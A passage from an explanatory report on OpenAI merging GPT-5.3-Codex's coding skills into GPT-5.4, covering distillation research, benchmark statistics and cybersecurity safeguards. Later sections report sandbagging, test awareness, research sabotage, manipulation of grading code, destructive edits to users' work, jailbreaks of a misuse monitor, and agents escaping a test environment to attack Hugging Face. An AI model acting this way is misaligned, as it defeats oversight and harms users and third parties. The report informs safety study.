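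Their own method recovered 97% by combining the two approaches. They first averaged the weights of the student and all six specialists, which brought the student's likely next tokens closer to those of its teachers. They then distilled the specialists into the averaged model, using tasks that a specialist had solved but the original student had not. Without the averaged starting point, recovery in the main distillation stage fell from 91% to 71%. The specialists led the original student by only 3.6 points on average, so the differences are smaller than these percentages suggest. Still, the result shows that weight merging can prepare a model for distillation even when it works poorly alone.

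Newer work tries to improve merging without a full training run. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), each specialist answers problems from its own domain. The method then measures what passes through each layer of the specialist's network as it processes its successful answers, and uses the measurements from all the specialists to calculate the layers of the combined model.

OpenAI could have merged the weights of GPT-5.3-Codex and the general model only if the two had compatible architectures and, in practice, had been trained from the same starting model. Distillation, which trains the general model on examples written by the specialist, requires neither.

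### When one skill damages another

All of these methods must deal with interference, in which training that improves one skill makes another worse. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, calls this a "see-saw effect". Kuaishou's developers distilled five specialists, covering agentic software engineering, terminal use, web coding, general agentic reasoning and general knowledge, rather than averaging their weights, because they expected averaging to disrupt what each had learned.

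Wu and colleagues measured interference by testing each specialist outside its own subject. Training on science improved performance in mathematics, and training on mathematics raised a science score by about five points. But training on instruction following cut the smaller model's score for tool use by 9.8 points, and the loss grew as training continued. A coding agent needs both skills, since it has to follow detailed requests and call its tools correctly.

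The specialists' weights showed a similar pattern. Training on mathematics, science and coding changed the weights in slightly similar directions, while the changes from instruction following and tool use were almost unrelated to the rest. Related skills can reinforce one another when a developer combines them, but unrelated skills get little help from the others and depend on their own share of the training or of the merged weights.

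The scores for the 4-billion-parameter model show how this affected each method. The computing time includes training the specialists where the method requires them.

| Skill and test | Before | Specialist | Joint training | Distillation | Weight merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.6 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| Instruction following, IFBench | 30.3 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 | 41.0 |
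| Tool use, BFCL v3 | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| Computing time, GPU-hours | – | 5,220 | 3,042 | 5,960 | 5,220 |

Every method kept almost all of the gain in coding. For instruction following, joint training kept only about half of the gain and weight merging kept 57%, while distillation kept 91%. Joint training gave the model too little practice at following instructions, because those tasks made up only 19% of the mixture and training on the other subjects did not help. A developer could raise that share, but only by reducing the share of other subjects.

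Merging can sometimes weaken coding skills. In *To Mix or To Merge*, merging the coding specialist with the mathematics specialist lowered its score on the older version of LiveCodeBench from 65.0 to 60.4, while merging it with the tool-use specialist raised the score to 66.5. *To Mix or To Merge* found little interference overall, so two particular skills can combine poorly even when the average result is good.

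Another problem is that long agentic tasks produce far more tokens than short questions, so they dominate each update if training counts every token equally. Liang and colleagues found that the agent's score on business tasks fell from 72.9 to 69.3 under ordinary distillation, even though those tasks had the largest influence on training. Giving each specialist equal weight, regardless of how long its answers were, was one of the changes that contributed most to their final result.

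General skills need protection as well. After distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 3.9 points lower on a test of creative writing, even though Xiaomi had used an earlier version of the student as the teacher for that skill. NVIDIA also uses an earlier version of the student to teach subjects that no specialist covers. For a later model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it reserved 10% of the mixture in the first distillation stage for this "self-anchor". When Liang and colleagues removed such an anchor from their method, recovery fell from 91% to 61%.

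## Did the general model code as well as the specialist?

Judging by test results, GPT-5.4 coded about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex. In OpenAI's results from March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on one coding test and slightly lower on the other. In independent tests, sometimes one model scored higher and sometimes the other, mostly by margins that chance could explain. GPT-5.4 improved more clearly in web research and office work.

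### What the tests ask, and what OpenAI found

OpenAI compared the two models' coding on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model gets a code repository and a real problem to solve in it, such as a reported bug, and tests check whether its changes work. The public version has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

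Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, from system administration to training other models. In one example from the *Terminal-Bench 2.0* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, the model has to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews, keep the finished file under 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private set of reviews. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes every check.

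The other four tests cover more than programming:

- **OSWorld-Verified** asks a model to complete tasks on a desktop computer, using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.
- **Toolathlon** asks for jobs that run across several tools. In one, the model reads emails, extracts students' assignments, uploads and grades them, and records the marks in a spreadsheet.
- **BrowseComp** asks for facts that are hard to find on the web.
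- **GDPval** asks for work products from 44 occupations, such as presentations and care schedules. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work equals or beats a professional's.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% | +0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% | −2.2 |
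| OSWorld-Verified | 47.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% | +1.0 |
| Toolathlon | 46.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% | +2.7 |
| BrowseComp | 65.8% | 77.3% | 82.7% | +5.4 |
| GDPval | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% | +12.1 |

OpenAI generally used the xhigh setting and ran the tests in a research environment, where results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT.

SWE-Bench Pro is a weak test of whether GPT-5.4 kept the specialist's skills, because GPT-5.2 scored only 1.2 points below GPT-5.3-Codex. Terminal-Bench is a better test, because the specialist led GPT-5.2 by 15.1 points. GPT-5.4 made up 12.9 of those points, or 85%, close to the 88% that Xiaomi's and NVIDIA's distilled models made up on SWE-Bench Verified. This comparison assumes that GPT-5.4 started from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

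The largest gain was on GDPval, a test OpenAI designed. Its tasks are well specified, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles vague requests. The conditions may also have differed, because OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex custom skills for the test in February and did not say whether GPT-5.4 had them. Scores on other professional tests changed less. On FinanceAgent, a test of financial analysis, GPT-5.4 scored 56.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex 54.0%, both below GPT-5.2's 59.5%.

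Part of the BrowseComp gain may come from the search tool rather than the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2, after changes to its search system, and blocked more websites that contain the answers. It gave no test date for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Why the specialist's desktop score jumped

In February, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified. In March, it raised the same model's score to 74.0%. The increase came from a new API setting that keeps screenshots at their original resolution.

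Resolution matters because the model clicks by giving coordinates. The API's `high` setting limits the longer side of an image to 2,048 pixels, so a screenshot of a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screen would shrink to 2,048 by 1,152. A button 30 pixels wide would shrink to 16, small text might blur, and an error of a few pixels could put the click on the wrong button. The new `original` setting allows up to 6,000 pixels on the longer side, so the model would receive this screenshot unchanged.

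With the old figure, GPT-5.4 would appear to lead the specialist by 10.3 points, but the image setting accounts for 9.3 of them. Scores rose sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.3-Codex had already achieved nearly all of that gain a month earlier. The Decoder presented GPT-5.4's score as the first to surpass the human result of 72.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex also surpasses it with full-resolution screenshots.

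Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI reported a score of 37.9% for GPT-5.2 in February and 47.3% in March. The score for GPT-5.3-Codex rose by almost the same amount, but OpenAI explained only the GPT-5.3-Codex change in its footnote.

### Could chance explain the coding gaps?

GPT-5.4's lead on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about seven of the 731 tasks, and its deficit on Terminal-Bench to about two of the 89. To judge gaps this small, we can treat each test as a sample of all the similar tasks that its designers might have chosen. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move with a different sample:

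standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For GPT-5.4, the formula gives √(0.577 × 0.423 ÷ 731) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points, on SWE-Bench Pro and √(0.751 × 0.249 ÷ 89) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points, on Terminal-Bench. The gap between two models' scores has a larger error than either score because both are uncertain. It equals the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

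| Test | Gap in points | Gap in tasks | Standard error of GPT-5.4's score | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.9 | about 7 of 731 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | −2.2 | about 2 of 89 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Both gaps are about a third of a standard error, and researchers usually look for about two before treating a gap as real.

The calculation is rough because it assumes each model tried each task once and the two models' results were independent. OpenAI probably averaged several runs on Terminal-Bench, since no whole number of tasks out of 89 gives 75.1% or 77.3%. Five runs per task would fit, with 334 and 344 successes in 445 attempts. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard for version 2.1 also uses five runs per task, and gives errors of about two points.

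Repeated runs average out luck on tasks that a model solves only some of the time. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, found in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on another third and failed every time on the rest.

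Suppose Terminal-Bench had the same proportions, and a model had a 50% chance of passing each task in the mixed third. The standard error from chance would then be 3.1 points for a single run and 1.4 points for an average of five. For the gap between two models' five-run averages, it would be about 1.9 points, so a 2.2-point loss could still be chance, even if we cared only about these 89 tasks. More runs would not reduce the error that comes from testing only 89 tasks.

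Comparing the models task by task also reduces the error, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both models' scores. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the gap. OpenAI published only total scores, but an academic test gives enough detail for an estimate.

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested both models on the same 199 programming tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 77 (38.7%) and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 72 (36.2%). The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. These figures imply that their results differed on about 53 tasks, of which GPT-5.4 solved about 29 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 24.

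paired standard error ≈ √53 ÷ 199 ≈ 3.7 points

Without pairing, the error would be 4.9 points. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.5 points is smaller than either.

If the models differed on the same share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 27%, the standard error of that gap would fall from 2.6 to 1.9 points, still twice the gap. A lead of seven tasks would reach two standard errors only if the models had different results on at most about a dozen of the 731 tasks, and models that agreed so closely would be almost interchangeable.

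### Was GPT-5.4 faster?

OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro while taking less time, across levels of reasoning effort. It estimated those times by observing how its models behaved in production and running an offline simulation that accounted for how long the tools ran and how many tokens the model took in and generated. It warned that actual times could vary substantially.

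On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, Vals AI recorded a duration of 17 minutes 8 seconds for GPT-5.4 at xhigh, compared with 8 minutes 26 seconds for GPT-5.3-Codex. Vals AI did not state the effort setting for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it may have had less time to reason, and the load on OpenAI's servers may also have differed. The result doesn't refute OpenAI's estimate, which was for a different test, but it is a reason to doubt that GPT-5.4 was generally faster. The Decoder called speed GPT-5.4's real advantage for coding, but was referring to fast mode, which costs extra.

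### What independent tests found

TensorBench is the most even comparison, because both models ran in Codex's terminal program at xhigh. Its tasks involve adding features to Scorch, an open-source framework for calculations on large arrays of numbers, or reorganising its code.

GPT-5.4 led slightly overall, but the gap between the models was larger on some types of task. GPT-5.4 solved 10 of the 37 tasks that changed the scheduler, the part of Scorch that plans how to carry out a calculation, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved 3. On the 99 tasks that added or changed functions for users, GPT-5.4 solved 45 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 51. Scheduler tasks often require coordinated changes in several parts of the program, so GPT-5.4 may have been better at wide-ranging changes and slightly worse at more contained ones. With six categories to compare, though, one large difference could easily appear by chance.

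Both models did poorly on tasks with long instructions. On the quarter of tasks with the longest descriptions, GPT-5.4 solved 16% and GPT-5.3-Codex 12%, compared with 44% and 48% on the next-longest quarter. The merger seems to have done little to help with this, which matters for Codex users who write detailed plans.

TensorBench has two weaknesses as a test of agentic coding. First, it counts a task as solved if the project's existing tests and the agent's own new tests all pass, with no hidden tests to check the new feature. Two AI judges looked for tricks such as meaningless tests and found them in no more than 1.5% of the runs they ruled on for either model, so deliberate cheating is an unlikely explanation for the scores. Second, agents were instructed not to run the test suite, which discouraged the cycle of testing and correction that Codex models learn in training.

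GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.4 in Vals AI's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 64.05% (57 tasks) against 58.43% (52 tasks). GPT-5.2 solved 46 tasks, so by this measure GPT-5.4 closed only about half of the specialist's lead over GPT-5.2. But the 5.6-point gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 is again smaller than its standard error, which is about seven points when the results are not paired by task.

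Vals AI ran the models in Terminus 2, a basic harness, while OpenAI used Codex, according to *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, a comparison on a personal website. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 13 points lower in Vals AI's test than in OpenAI's, and GPT-5.4 scored 17 points lower. The specialist lost fewer points even though OpenAI trained its Codex models in their own harness, so these results give no sign that the general model adapted better to a different one.

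Differences like these are why Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and agent. CAIS found the same effect on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus 2. That 4.2-point gap is more than four times as large as GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's results. CAIS did not include GPT-5.3-Codex in this check.

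CAIS also found that some SWE-Bench Pro setups let an agent cheat by searching the project's git history, the record of its changes, for the official fix or by downloading the repaired code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked several GitHub addresses, but warned that more powerful models might find other ways to cheat. CAIS's score for GPT-5.4 in Codex was three points below OpenAI's. Chance or other differences in the setup could explain the gap, and CAIS did not show that leaked answers had raised OpenAI's score.

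METR's tests cover longer work. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that it predicts an agent will complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Aigazine, a news site, reported a horizon of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, but on 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its method that had affected its measurements. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4.

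These two secondhand figures can't establish which model was better. METR (2026) says it has only about 230 tasks and that its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, which would put GPT-5.4 anywhere from about 3 to 11 hours. The scoring rules matter even more. In the 5.7-hour estimate, attempts where the model manipulated the code that graded it are counted as failures. Smith reports about 13 hours if they are counted as successes. The same choice later moved the estimate for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

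In WeirdML, a smaller test, models write machine-learning programs for unusual data and have five rounds to improve them. According to Aigazine, GPT-5.4 scored 77.7%, just behind GPT-5.3-Codex and within the margin of error. The site had earlier reported 79.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Some of these tests soon became too easy to separate the best models. Vals AI had stopped running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on new models for this reason by June 2026, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* shows that it had also retired the next version by October. Terminal-Bench's developers also cited saturated tasks when they released a harder version 3.0. The March scores are still useful for comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.3-Codex, but a model that scores 75% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is no longer among the leaders.

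### What users noticed

Users' reports are less controlled than benchmarks, but they cover qualities that benchmarks mostly leave out, such as how a web page looks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of early reactions in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. Among those who compared the two models directly, Eleanor Berger found GPT-5.4 as precise as GPT-5.3-Codex, "maybe a bit better", and preferred the coding solutions it chose. Danielle Fong called it at least as powerful as the last Codex model, but had not yet tested it fully.

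Matt Shumer, who tested GPT-5.4 for a week, described it as extremely reliable inside Codex, but in OpenClaw, a different agent, it kept stopping before finishing a task. He also rated its taste in interface design far below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.4 produced noticeably more attractive and functional interfaces than its own earlier models, which doesn't contradict Shumer's comparison with rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Shumer that the company would be able to fix these problems.

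Some developers still preferred the specialist, as the forum complaints about its removal showed, though much of their frustration concerned usage limits.

Mowshowitz also polled his followers, and 40% of those who now chose a GPT model for coding said they were switching because of GPT-5.4. This surprised him, because they could already have used GPT-5.3-Codex. His followers are not a representative sample, and he had not coded with the new model himself. He thought one plausible explanation was that GPT-5.4 was "basically GPT-5.3-Codex turned into a general chat model", with similar core abilities but more uses. That would fit both the nearly equal coding scores and the enthusiasm of people who had never switched to the specialist.

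## What happened to safety when the coding skills moved?

GPT-5.4 was nearly as capable of attacking computer systems as GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI gave it the same High grade for cybersecurity. Coding and hacking skills are hard to separate, because a model that can find a bug in unfamiliar code and test a fix can also find one that would let an intruder in. When OpenAI moved the coding skills into a general model, it had to extend its safeguards for a coding model to everyone who used GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT and the API.

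### What the High grade means

The grade comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for grading dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards each grade requires. The framework has two grades, High and the more severe Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

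OpenAI did not claim that either model could do these things. It studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a warning threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers strong results on these tests necessary but not sufficient for the High grade. After seeing the scores, it could no longer rule out that the model belonged in that grade, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

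A month later GPT-5.4 also met the thresholds and became the first general-purpose model to get these safeguards. OpenAI was already treating its general models as High in biology and chemistry, so only the cybersecurity safeguards were new to ChatGPT users.

### Safeguards and false alarms

OpenAI trained both models to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as writing malware or stealing passwords, while helping with most security work. This is difficult because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. For example, a specialist hired to break into a company's network and report its weak points needs much the same help as a criminal.

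OpenAI therefore also monitors how people use the models. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model rates how risky they are. Repeated flags can lead to human review, restrictions or a ban. People who regularly need help with riskier tasks for legitimate work can verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but they can lose access if they misuse it.

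OpenAI also delayed full API access for GPT-5.3-Codex, which would have let developers automate the model's use at scale. OpenAI offered $10 million in API credits to developers working on cyber defence, according to *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026).

The monitor produced many false alarms. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately difficult set of borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. Recall is the share of risky examples the monitor caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

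| What the monitor checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

If the set contained 100 risky responses, the monitor would catch about 89 of them and also flag about 280 acceptable ones (88.8 ÷ 0.241 ≈ 368 flags in total). The rates on ordinary traffic would be different, because most requests are easier to judge. OpenAI accepted low precision to catch more dangerous requests. But false alarms can make the system less safe, since reviewers working through hundreds of harmless cases may take longer to find a real attacker.

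Outside testers and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) also spent 3,526 hours testing the monitor before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting prohibited answers that work across many requests, and 132 other cases where the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed more work but that the other layers of protection reduced the risk enough for a release.

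OpenAI had previously moved users of GPT-5.3-Codex who were flagged as suspicious to a less capable model, so a false alarm could leave a developer with a weaker model for ordinary coding. With GPT-5.4, it stopped doing this and began blocking individual high-risk messages from customers whose data it does not retain, unless they had joined the trusted-access programme. For other customers, it continued to monitor use and act against accounts afterwards. OpenAI probably treats the two groups differently because it would be hard to investigate an account later without stored conversations.

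A false alarm that blocks one message is less disruptive than one that switches the user to another model, but OpenAI did not publish new precision figures with GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether false alarms became less common. In tests of the model's training alone, without the monitor, 97.8% of GPT-5.4's responses to difficult examples from real use complied with OpenAI's cybersecurity policy, compared with 96.6% for GPT-5.2. On artificial examples, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, at 98.7% compared with 99.3%.

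### Was GPT-5.4 the weaker hacker?

GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's tests, but not on every test that Irregular, an AI security lab, ran on both models before release.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range (OpenAI), scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| CVE-Bench (OpenAI) | 87% | 90% | 86.3% |
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% | 88% |
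| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Getting past defences (Irregular) | 52% | 53% | 48% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular), challenges solved | – | 0 | 5 of 11 |

Cyber Range is a set of simulated computer networks. OpenAI gives the model a goal, such as reaching a protected machine, and the model has to plan the attack, find weaknesses and combine them. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had different results on only one of the 15 scenarios, which involved a firewall. GPT-5.2 passed seven of the 11 scenarios OpenAI had also run on it, while the two newer models both passed the same ten of those 11.

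A model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds. A model that succeeds once therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds every time, and a single lucky attempt could account for the difference between 12 and 11.

CVE-Bench asks a model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, for a total of 102 attempts. GPT-5.4's score corresponds to 88 successes and GPT-5.3-Codex's to about 92, so this gap could also be chance. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for the High grade, so the CVE-Bench scores alone don't explain why those two models received different grades.

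Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests longer operations in which the model must keep track of its situation and recover from mistakes. GPT-5.4 solved five of the 11 challenges and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none, though only 11% of GPT-5.4's attempts succeeded on average. Irregular took GPT-5.4's result as a sign of greater ability on long operations, but the harness may have contributed to the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex ran in Codex's terminal program, where it often gave up or asked for hints, and Irregular had to restart it. The older GPT-5.2, run in Irregular's own harness, scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did not specify which harness Irregular used for GPT-5.4.

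All three tests are easier than a real attack in some respects. Cyber Range has no defenders to detect and respond to the intruder, and its networks contain less irrelevant material than real ones. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. OpenAI's third test, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, measures isolated skills along routes its designers planned. A high score on all three doesn't show that a model could run a campaign against a well-defended company.

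The tests could also underestimate the models' abilities, because a determined user might get more out of the models with better prompts, more time or further training. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for new flaws in real software, and the model was still producing new results after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis.

GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released on 17 March, illustrates how much a model's grade depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for High. OpenAI graded it below High, although it came close to GPT-5.4 on the two tests with published results, scoring 83.3% on CVE-Bench (three points lower) and 81.3% on the hacking puzzles (seven points lower). OpenAI gave no result for the Cyber Range, which tests whole operations. A weaker result there could justify the lower grade.

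### Leaving the user's work alone

A coding agent can also do damage by accident. A developer who asks it to "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" may want a few temporary files removed, but the commands that match those words can permanently delete a day's work. By default, Codex cannot edit files outside the current project or connect to the network. These limits protect the rest of the computer but not the developer's unfinished work, which is usually inside the project.

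OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the task. This may be because a model trying to get the project into a particular state takes an unexpected change to be an error.

To correct this, OpenAI added a simulated user to GPT-5.3-Codex's reinforcement learning. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model received a reward if it finished the task without reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's terminal program telling the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. It then built a test of whether the model preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions.

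GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on that test, so the general model had the specialist's caution as well as its coding skills.

This training has a possible weakness, because a model can avoid reverting the user's changes by never reverting anything, and developers sometimes want the agent to undo its own work. Suppose the agent changes 12 files over several hours, and the developer meanwhile fixes a price in one of them. If the developer then asks the agent to undo all its changes, restoring the original 12 files would erase the fix. The agent has to undo only its own edits to that file and keep the new price. Compaction may make this harder by removing details of the earlier edits from the model's context.

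OpenAI's later training also covered this situation, and it reported that on long, difficult tasks GPT-5.4 was much better than earlier models at tracking its own changes and undoing them without touching the user's. This is the more useful result for people who leave Codex running for hours, but the tests used simulated work, and a real project can go wrong in ways they did not cover.

### Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage

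Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined near-final versions of both models. When nothing in the instructions encouraged deception, GPT-5.4 behaved deceptively in about 1% of cases, a rate similar to GPT-5.3-Codex's and lower than GPT-5.2's. Apollo saw no cases in which GPT-5.4 secretly worked against its developers.

In 21.3% of cases, GPT-5.4 also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, a higher rate than for earlier models. This weakens the evidence from the low deception rate, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The same problem affects Apollo's tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged without being given a reason. GPT-5.4 did so only when the test gave it a goal that low scores would serve, but its reasoning suggested that it often recognised the test and chose not to manipulate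 the result.

Apollo separately measured whether the models could sabotage AI research when told to. On the best of ten attempts at each task, GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. OpenAI reported an average score of 0.56 for GPT-5.4 next to the 0.88, but those two figures are not directly comparable because only the 0.88 used the best of ten attempts.

GPT-5.2 had scored 0.75 on the same basis. GPT-5.4 therefore had none of GPT-5.3-Codex's advantage in sabotage, although it had most of the advantage in coding and simulated network attacks. GPT-5.4's lower score is mildly reassuring, since Apollo had warned that GPT-5.3-Codex's results made it harder to argue that a model was safe because it lacked the ability to do harm. But the tasks were short, ran in a simple simulation, and did not test whether either model could succeed under realistic monitoring.

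GPT-5.4's reasoning is also easier to read, which should help people who supervise the model. Apollo found unusual mixtures of languages in 29.5% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning samples and 0.5% of GPT-5.4's.

### Did the February release break California law?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Companies largely write their own rules, but they can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

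Within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's launch, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this law. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as the model acting deceptively or undermining its developers' work, when a company makes heavy internal use of a High model. These are separate from the safeguards that stop customers misusing the model. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High grade had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI had released the model without meeting it.

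OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had already set out its defence in the system card it published with the model. There, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

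Critics rejected the first part of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which the Midas Project published, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own rules can fix it before a release, but OpenAI explained its reading only when it released the model.

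The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and relied on expert judgement and substitutes such as Terminal-Bench. Vals AI's runs of that test lasted only minutes, so it is a poor guide to what a model might do over days. But OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the Cyber Range results suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy", and reported that the US government's testers had seen progress continue for tens of hours. Those testers had given the model a task, which is different from a model pursuing its own aim, but their result makes it harder to be confident that the model lacked such autonomy.

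The interpretation mattered because OpenAI's existing precautions would probably not have met the stricter reading. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

OpenAI took the same position in the GPT-5.4 card, saying it had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control, or that it had the long-range autonomy to succeed. OpenAI again cited Terminal-Bench, and added that similar models such as GPT-5.3-Codex had shown limited coherence and persistence in internal use. That observation is more relevant than a benchmark score, but OpenAI gave no figures for it. OpenAI did not repeat the note about ambiguous wording, and referred to the work on evaluations and safeguards it had announced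 in February.

No public ruling or penalty over the GPT-5.3-Codex release is known. In February the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The formal investigation it later announced concerns a different event, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That event took place in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

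The attack revived the February argument. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. Even on OpenAI's narrower reading, a High model with that ability would need safeguards. But the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 had the same ability months earlier.

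California sued OpenAI in November (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists claims under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The Midas Project had meanwhile made further SB 53 allegations about later models, concerning risk ratings that OpenAI had promised in a separate framework in May. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

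## Did OpenAI keep to a single model line?

OpenAI released no new Codex models between March and the end of November 2026. Developers who used Codex got each new general model instead. But OpenAI kept making specialist models for computer security and biology, and other companies still offered GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Huet's statement and the releases that followed

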